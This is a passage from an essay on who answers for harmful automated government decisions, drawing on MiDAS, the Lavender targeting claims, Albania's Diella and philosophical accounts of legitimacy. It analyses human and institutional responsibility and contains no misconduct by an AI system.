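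The Dutch childcare scandal shows why it is useful to distinguish culpability from moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Officials who checked a high-scoring application could not say what had produced the score, so they lacked moral accountability. The tax authority gave its regulator false answers, which was a failure of public accountability. Nobody with the power to remove the nationality feature did so in time, which was a failure of active responsibility. But people had chosen to use nationality, so someone may still have been culpable.

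A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing about the others. For example, compensation can help a victim without anyone explaining what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that explainable software is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. A commander who knows her weapon is unpredictable can be to blame even if no engineer can explain what it did, and a perfectly readable formula does not help if nobody has the job of reading it.

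### Many contributors, or one person at the controls

The problem of many hands is older than government software, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980. Suppose an analyst designs a fraud score to predict a poorly chosen outcome, a manager lowers the score needed to flag someone, a contractor writes a confusing letter and a clerk orders the seizure of a bank account. The account holder owed nothing, but none of the four intended to take money from an innocent person, and each can blame the other three.

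Thompson did not think this let them off. Like Bovens, he wanted to judge officials on their own contributions, and he was sceptical of the excuse that someone else would have done the same. In the example, the manager is responsible for lowering the threshold if she could have found out how many false accusations would follow. Assigning blame this way takes investigation, but that practical difficulty doesn't mean nobody deserves blame.

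One person can also get nearly all the blame for an automated mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the operator in the car, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for failing to watch the road, but Uber had built the system and given her the job of sitting and watching it.

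Australia's health department drew attention to the answers of its aged care assessors, who had no power to change the algorithm's results.

### Lavender

The most serious claims about blame and automation concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. +972 Magazine (2024) published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and that at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune (2024) reported these claims but could not verify them.

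According to the officers, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). If both figures held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake, and one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours. The error rate excludes relatives and neighbours who died in the same strikes. Another officer said that Lavender identified suspects by their phones, and that most of the mistakes occurred because a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger (Common Dreams).

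The army disputes this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists. Both sides could be partly right, since the army may have required careful checks that officers did not carry out.

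Later reporting supported some of what the officers said about army policy. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an army intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army said the figures were incorrect. The figures also cover the whole war, so they do not measure Lavender's error rate.

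If the officers' account is right, commanders can be held responsible for the mistakes, because they knew the error rate and decided how much checking to require. Sparrow predicted that armies would stop relying on human approval because combat would become too fast for it. But the officers said they spent only 20 seconds on each check because the list was very long and most of the people on it were unimportant. The army could have waited for an analyst to check who was carrying a man's phone before bombing him at home. An officer who approved targets this way shares the blame, but that does not excuse the commanders who permitted it.

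If the army is right, analysts examined each target themselves and are responsible for their decisions in the ordinary way. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, because the army controls the records. This is a failure of public accountability, and would be even if Lavender were a simple list.

### MiDAS

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. It used logic trees, or branching sets of fixed rules. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system found claimants guilty of fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. It also looked back six years, so the agency accused people over benefits they had stopped claiming long before. The state seized wages and tax refunds to recover the money,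 as the Michigan Attorney General (2022) acknowledged when settling a lawsuit over the system.

Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases before August 2015, when the agency turned off automatic fraud findings. It also reports that an initial state review found an error rate of 93 per cent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says this rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed, so it can't be applied to all 50,000 cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

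The agency had little financial reason to look for these errors. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from US$3 million to more than US$69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review, and it laid off many of its staff.

Claimants sued the state in September 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could get money from the state, and the attorney general agreed to pay US$20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024). Split among all 40,000 people, the money would have come to US$500 each, but many did not qualify. The settlement covered only people whose assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015 (AI Incident Database). Michigan law gave people six months to notify the state of a claim, and that date was six months before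 the lawsuit began. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 therefore got nothing from the settlement, even if the mistake was clear.

### Whether the suppliers could be sued

Four claimants brought a separate federal case against FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, two companies that had worked on MiDAS. They sued under section 1983, a law that allows lawsuits over violations of constitutional rights, but normally only against people acting for the state. FAST argued that it had merely supplied software under a contract.

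In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that claimants could sue the companies as if they were part of the state, because they had worked so closely with the agency. A government contract alone would not have been enough. The companies' employees sat beside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. FAST had agreed to configure the system for fraud investigation and collections, and to produce the templates for its letters.

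The ruling did not find that the companies had done anything wrong. The evidence conflicted on whether FAST had helped write the questionnaires or had only supplied the templates. The agency had begun treating a failure to reply as fraud before it worked with FAST, and CSG said the agency alone set the rules. A trial might have established how much each had contributed, but *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the claimants settled with the contractors and dropped the case in January 2024.

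Claims against two agency supervisors had failed earlier. In American law, officials do not have to pay damages for violating someone's rights unless those rights were already clearly established. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the case against the supervisors continue, because the claimants alleged that the agency had taken their property without adequate notice or a hearing. In June 2023 the same court ruled that the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Without this immunity, officials might avoid difficult decisions for fear of personal bankruptcy. But it protects officials most when they do something new, and an agency that automates fraud findings is likely to be doing something no court has considered.

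### Where the gap was

This table compares the cases. The last column includes political and professional consequences as well as legal ones.

| Case | Who set the rule | Who could have stopped it | Who paid | Who faced consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials, with a Cabinet committee's approval | Ministers and department heads | The government | Two former officials, through corruption findings |
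| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority; the highest benefits court upheld full repayment | The authority, ministers and that court | The state | The cabinet, which resigned; the authority, which was fined |
| COMPAS in Loomis's case | Northpointe wrote the formula; the judge used the score | The judge and the Wisconsin Supreme Court | Nobody; the sentence stood | Nobody |
| Smart Check | Amsterdam's officials | The city, which did stop it | The city, for the project | Nobody |
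| Australian aged care | The health department | The department, the minister and parliament | Applicants given too little, unless a review helped | Nobody so far |
| South African grant | The government and its grants agency | The government; the courts, if the ruling survives the appeal | Applicants wrongly refused, so far | Nobody so far |
| MiDAS | The agency, with some help from contractors | The agency | The state; the contractors settled | Nobody, in the lawsuits described here |
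| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Army commanders | Army commanders | No compensation reported | No prosecution reported |

In each case, identifiable people set the rule or chose to use the system, and someone could have stopped it. Robodebt and MiDAS did most of their damage through fixed rules that any competent lawyer could have questioned. Their victims struggled to hold individuals to account mainly because of immunity law, time limits on claims, the legal definition of corruption and the difficulty of proving what officials knew.

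Smart Check comes closest to the gap Matthias described. Despite the team's tests, the bias reversed in the pilot for reasons nobody has established. If the reversal was unforeseeable, nobody deserves blame for it. But the city was measuring bias during the pilot and ended the trial when it saw the results, so the system did not run for years as MiDAS and Robodebt did. Language models may produce more errors of this kind. A ministry could test one on thousands of asylum files and still refuse a man because of some combination of facts the tests never included. There might be nobody to blame, but the ministry would still have made the decision, and could reverse it and compensate him.

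### Liability for the state and its suppliers

A legislature could make the state pay for wrongful automated decisions even if nobody was at fault, so victims would not have to work out which of many officials made the mistake. The payments should also be automatic. Suppose an agency wrongly takes $1,000 from each of 10,000 people. If it repays only the 500 who sue, it keeps $9.5 million. If it must find everyone and repay them with 20 per cent on top, it loses $2 million, which gives it a financial reason to test the software beforehand.

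Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that an organisation may not change its behaviour if it can easily afford to pay compensation, and a government pays with public money. A settlement can also prevent a trial that would have established who did what, as happened with Robodebt. Liability without fault is a good way to compensate people, but it needs to come with an inquiry that can compel evidence.

Suppliers could be liable too. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped people sue the companies that make or use AI systems. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw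 no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

The EU's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, makes software producers liable without proof of fault for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose only loss is a false debt or a refused visa cannot use it. Supplier liability alone would not have been enough in Michigan, because the agency itself had decided to treat a failure to respond as fraud. It would be fairer to make suppliers liable for defects in what they built or for hiding its limits, and agencies liable for the rules they chose.

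### A named official and the burden of proof

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose that for each important action of a system, at least one person involved in the system's design or use should understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that she may have to answer for the action. They call this condition tracing. A government could meet it by publishing the name of a senior official responsible for each system.

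This official would need the power to switch the system off without asking permission, or she would only be there to take the blame. She should also have to order random checks and publish the error rate, perhaps every three months. She could then not plead ignorance if 93 per cent of fraud findings were false, because finding out would have been her job. Sparrow's worry about punishing people for things they could not control would still apply to errors that good checks would have missed. She should have to explain and correct those errors but not be punished for them.

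Shifting the burden of proof to the agency would often help victims more than finding someone to blame. Under both Robodebt and MiDAS, agencies treated a person's failure to reply as proof against her. An agency should have to produce evidence of a debt or fraud before it takes any money. This would delay some valid findings, but at the 93% error rate of MiDAS's unreviewed findings, it would prevent 93 false findings for every 7 valid ones it delayed.

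The burden of proof matters again when victims seek damages. In the Michigan case, the claimants said they had not seen the agency's questionnaires and notices, and the supplier, FAST, argued that badly written forms could not have harmed people who never received them. The court found that someone had been logging in to the claimants' online accounts around the time the agency sent the forms, and let the claim continue. A rule that presumed the defective notices had caused the harm, unless the agency or supplier proved otherwise, would have spared the claimants this argument and put the burden of proof on the organisations that hold the records.

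### Legal personhood for the machine

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have "electronic personhood", which would make the robot itself liable for damage. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no feelings. But a robot, unlike a company, would have only the assets its owner gave it. An owner could put $10,000 in the robot's account and leave victims to sue the robot for $10 million. A legislature could require insurance to prevent this, but it could impose the same requirement on the owner without making the robot a person.

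The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing the machine. Even if that made sense for some future robot, it would do little for people the state has wronged. The state is already a legal person that can pay them, and its officials can be questioned about why they bought and used the system, which a software agent taking their place in court could not explain.

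## Whether a state may hand such decisions to a machine

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included a piece of software, Diella, as a minister. He said it would make every decision on public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts. He promised that this would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption*. The plan raised the question of whether a state is entitled to let software decide, even when the software decides well. Losing a tender is not coercive, since the state takes nothing from the losing firm, but the question applies equally to detention and deportation.

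### What Diella does

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By that September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to the Council of Ministers' description, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. About 36,000 documents from the website carried its digital seal.

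Rama's plan for procurement went much further. AI would handle 95 per cent of it and officials would stop evaluating bids, though one would still sign at the end (Lajmifundit, *Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale*). The government has not yet carried this out. In February 2026 Diella was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). In March Rama set 2027 as the target for AI in procurement (NOA, *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama*, 2026). He later said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had cleared them, and that the government was ready to start building (Albeu, *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*).

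By November 2026 the plan sounded more modest. AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a file on each business so firms would not have to gather paperwork for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). These tasks are closer to an office assistant's than a minister's, although a risk analysis can still affect who wins a contract.

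### Who answers for Diella in law

The presidential decree that appointed Rama made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella addressed parliament that month in Rama's speaking time, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports. The actor Anila Bisha, who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent, is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, a private company and the agency that runs Diella, but she could not sue Diella because it is not a legal person.

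Albania's Constitutional Court confirmed this after 39 opposition members of parliament asked it to strike down the parts of two decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), and found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet. Using a tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. The official or body that holds the power by law remains responsible for whatever it does through AI. So if software one day ranks the bids for a road wrongly, the public body that awards the contract must answer for it.

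When Rama announced the plan, a Facebook user predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella" (quoted in Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025)). The court ruled out that excuse, at least in principle. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it held that institutions may not use the technology to avoid responsibility, and that they need a clear legal basis for AI, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

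But the court did not examine the merits of the challenge. It held that the disputed clauses applied only to Rama and set no general rule, so the members of parliament could not challenge them in this way. Its remarks on legal basis and oversight are therefore guidance for later cases and do not settle whether a particular procurement system would be lawful. Two dissenting judges thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions.

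### The corruption case against the agency's leaders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella, is at the centre of a corruption investigation. In December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials. Prosecutors accuse the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of manipulating tenders as part of a criminal group. They accuse two other men of intimidating competitors into withdrawing their appeals, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, and a court has ordered the seizure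 of more than €40 million in assets. The accusations remain unproven. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and in November Karçanaj was still reporting to prosecutors.

Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that the software is biased or defective. But it casts doubt on Rama's promise that software would end corruption. Prosecutors allege that officials favoured certain companies by setting the criteria unlawfully. Suppose a rigged tender for school computers accepts only firms that have completed three contracts of a kind that just one firm has ever held. Even software that can't be bribed would apply this requirement and choose that firm. To prevent this, someone independent would have to check the criteria before bidding starts, and that check would work just as well if officials, rather than software, evaluated the bids.

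### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

Even if the original plan had worked and software had awarded every contract honestly, there would still be a reason to object. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that a legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it. Reliance on some algorithmic systems limits both, so "algocracy" (rule by algorithm) threatens the legitimacy of the decisions, however good they are.

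Legitimacy requires some participation and understanding, but how much is unclear. Few citizens understand the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, and no defendant joins in the judge's deliberations. If everyone had to understand and take part in every decision, no state would be legitimate. A weaker, more plausible requirement is that citizens can help choose the rules and the people who apply them, and that someone can explain a decision and respond to objections. A central bank can meet this requirement because its economists can defend the model to parliament, but a ministry cannot if even its experts are unable to reconstruct why the software refused someone.

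Systems differ in whether they limit understanding and participation. Robodebt's formula is easy to follow because it only requires dividing by 26, and Amsterdam's officials could plot every curve in Smart Check. Danaher's claim fits language models much better, because the reasons they write may not be the real ones. A system can also limit participation without limiting understanding. Some South African grant applicants knew exactly why the system had rejected them but could not submit the evidence that would have changed the result.

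*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity can make power illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of officials' obligations and the public's rights. American juries, for example, normally give no reasons for a verdict, yet few people think this alone makes a conviction illegitimate, since the defendant has heard the evidence in open court and can appeal. But when a ministry cancels a woman's visa and cannot tell her why, she has nothing to argue against. The reply is right, and it makes Danaher's argument more useful, because a court can ask which duty the opacity has prevented officials from carrying out.

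The same paper argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. If so, the standards for judging human government would apply to them with less force, and critics would need new grounds for calling them illegitimate. This would matter if software governed by itself. But in the cases from Robodebt to Diella, officials chose the system and kept the legal power, so they still have the duties.

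### Four views of what gives a decision authority

The simplest defence of handing decisions to software is that people would be better off. The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that a form of government is legitimate if it produces better results for people over time than any feasible alternative, and that democracy has no other claim to legitimacy. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh took a similar approach to courts in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), arguing that software should be evaluated by the quality of its work rather than the process behind it. He proposed that a panel compare opinions by software and by human judges, and that society accept the software as a judge if its opinions were at least as persuasive.

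Other philosophers think that authority depends on reasons that people can assess. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether power over them is being used legitimately and by someone with the authority to use it. Those with power therefore owe an explanation to the community as a whole, as well as to the people they decide about. Kate Vredenburgh starts from the individual in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People cannot easily leave the institutions that govern them, so they need to know the rules in advance in order to plan, and the reasons afterwards in order to challenge mistakes. She calls this informed self-advocacy. (European law gives people some rights to such reasons.)

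A third view is that authority comes from democratic authorisation, and Slater argued in 2025 that accuracy cannot replace it. David Estlund made a related argument about rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008), that being right does not make someone the boss. A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she has no right to lock his fridge. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about applying this view to automated systems. They think consent often fails, because people rarely choose to be subject to these systems and cannot understand what they would be agreeing to.

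Finally, some people hold that respect for the person being judged requires a human to make certain decisions. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror who sends someone to prison knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and she decides as that person's equal. Software could not be put on trial, even if it were more accurate or easier to explain.

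### A detention system that nobody authorised

Robodebt was wrong under all four views, since it met none of their standards. The views differ on systems that do well by some standards and badly by others.

Suppose a country's judges decide each year which of 10,000 defendants to jail before trial. They jail 3,000, and 700 of the people they release commit a serious crime. A senior court administrator then connects new software to the police computers, and officers detain whomever it selects. It selects 2,400 people, and only 500 of those released commit a serious crime. Its errors are spread no more unevenly across ethnic groups than the judges' errors were. Every defendant gets a page explaining the result and can have mistakes corrected. But parliament never voted on the system, no minister approved it, and judges still have the legal responsibility for these decisions.

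Arneson's view favours keeping the software, because there are 600 fewer people in jail and 200 fewer serious crimes. He would also have to consider the long-term results, since a country where administrators can take over a court's powers whenever they have good software will eventually get bad software. But if nobody would ever copy this administrator, the outcome view gives no remaining reason to object. That seems to miss something, because the 2,400 people in jail could still fairly ask what right the administrator had to put them there.

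Slater's view rules out the system. The administrator is like a retired judge with a perfect record who starts signing detention orders. The police should ignore the orders, even if every one is correct, because the judge no longer has the authority to issue them.

Lazar and Vredenburgh both care about reasons, but their accounts lead to different judgments of this system. It largely satisfies Vredenburgh's concern with self-advocacy, because a defendant can see what counted against her and correct it. It fails Lazar's test, because members of the public who examined it would discover that nobody with authority had approved it. A full explanation makes that defect easier to see but does not fix it.

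Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation creates a new relationship of power, which needs its own justification, if it changes who holds the power or what they can do with it. They therefore reject the kind of argument the administrator might make, that nothing needed new approval because the state already had the power to detain people. Their example is COMPAS, which gave its developer some of the state's influence over pretrial detention. The change is greater in the invented case, because the administrator has taken the decision away from the judges altogether.

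Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object to the system too, but theirs is the only objection that would survive if parliament approved it tomorrow.

### A detention system that nobody can explain

Now suppose that, after a long public debate, parliament does approve a system with the same error rates. This one is a learned model so complex that neither its developers nor the court can find out why it jailed a particular person.

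Under the outcome view, it is still acceptable, provided the results are as good as they look. That is hard to establish because, as in the New York study of judges, nobody knows what the people who were jailed would have done if released. Without reasons, the ministry also has fewer ways to notice that the software has started to rely on something absurd.

Slater's view appears to allow the system, since a legislature has authorised it. But a legislature can only authorise what it has some grasp of. If members know the error rates and have decided which mistakes to tolerate, their vote means something. It means much less if the developer retrains the model three months later and changes whom it selects, because nobody voted on the new version. The statute would at least have to require new tests and fresh approval after each important change. (The choice of a model's values raises the same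 difficulty, since a developer may make that choice before any legislator is involved.)

Both versions of the reasons view rule out using the system to jail people. The defendant cannot argue against grounds she does not know. The public can check the error rates and the parliamentary record, which partly meets Lazar's requirement, but it cannot tell whether the software's decisions rest on grounds the law permits. A court could discover that the model relied on a defendant's religion only if someone thought to test for it.

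The argument from authorisation is also weakest for some of the people who need protection most. The woman whose visa the ministry cancels has no vote in the country that may deport her. A majority's approval of the software justifies its use to citizens who could have voted against it, but not to her. If the ministry gives her the real reason, she can at least show that it is false. The state therefore needs both a vote and an explanation when it uses force.

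Brennan-Marquez and Henderson object to this system as much as to the first. Their view is most convincing when the decision requires assessing the person, such as whether she is sorry or deserves mercy. It is much less convincing when the decision applies a fixed rule to agreed facts. Few people feel insulted when a computer calculates their tax. Even in detention cases, returning the decisions to judges would mean jailing 600 more people a year. Someone jailed only because a judge misjudged her may not feel more respected than if the system had released her.

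The view also requires more than a human signature. A judge who signed 50 detention orders an hour on the software's advice would not have judged the cases herself, even though she could one day be jailed under the same system.

### Whether people accept automated decisions

Public approval of a system does not establish that the state is entitled to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt call such approval descriptive legitimacy, which depends on what people believe, and trace the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. Normative legitimacy depends on whether the power meets the conditions that would justify it. The two can differ, as they did when the public admired Enron before its fraud came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap to be especially wide for automated decisions, because the software seems objective, companies keep its workings secret, and people stop questioning a service once they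 use it every day. In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, which shows that the project impressed people but has no bearing on whether it may award contracts.

Public opinion still matters, because a government may drop a system if people won't tolerate it. Experiments have tested what makes people more willing to accept these systems. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen asked participants to read about an algorithm's role in either a visa refusal or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, and it also partly increased trust in the human official. The effects differed between the two situations, so an explanation that reassures a visa applicant may do less for someone suspected of fraud.

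Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022), in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical public decisions that varied in importance, in error rate and in whether a person oversaw the algorithm. Human oversight raised the ratings, especially for important matters such as parole and policing, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. Participants also marked human decision-makers down more than algorithms for the same mistakes.

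These were reactions to short descriptions, and someone who has just lost her own visa might feel differently. But the result about oversight is worrying, because people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes. A ministry could make its software more popular by adding an official who approves every output, even if that official never corrects one.
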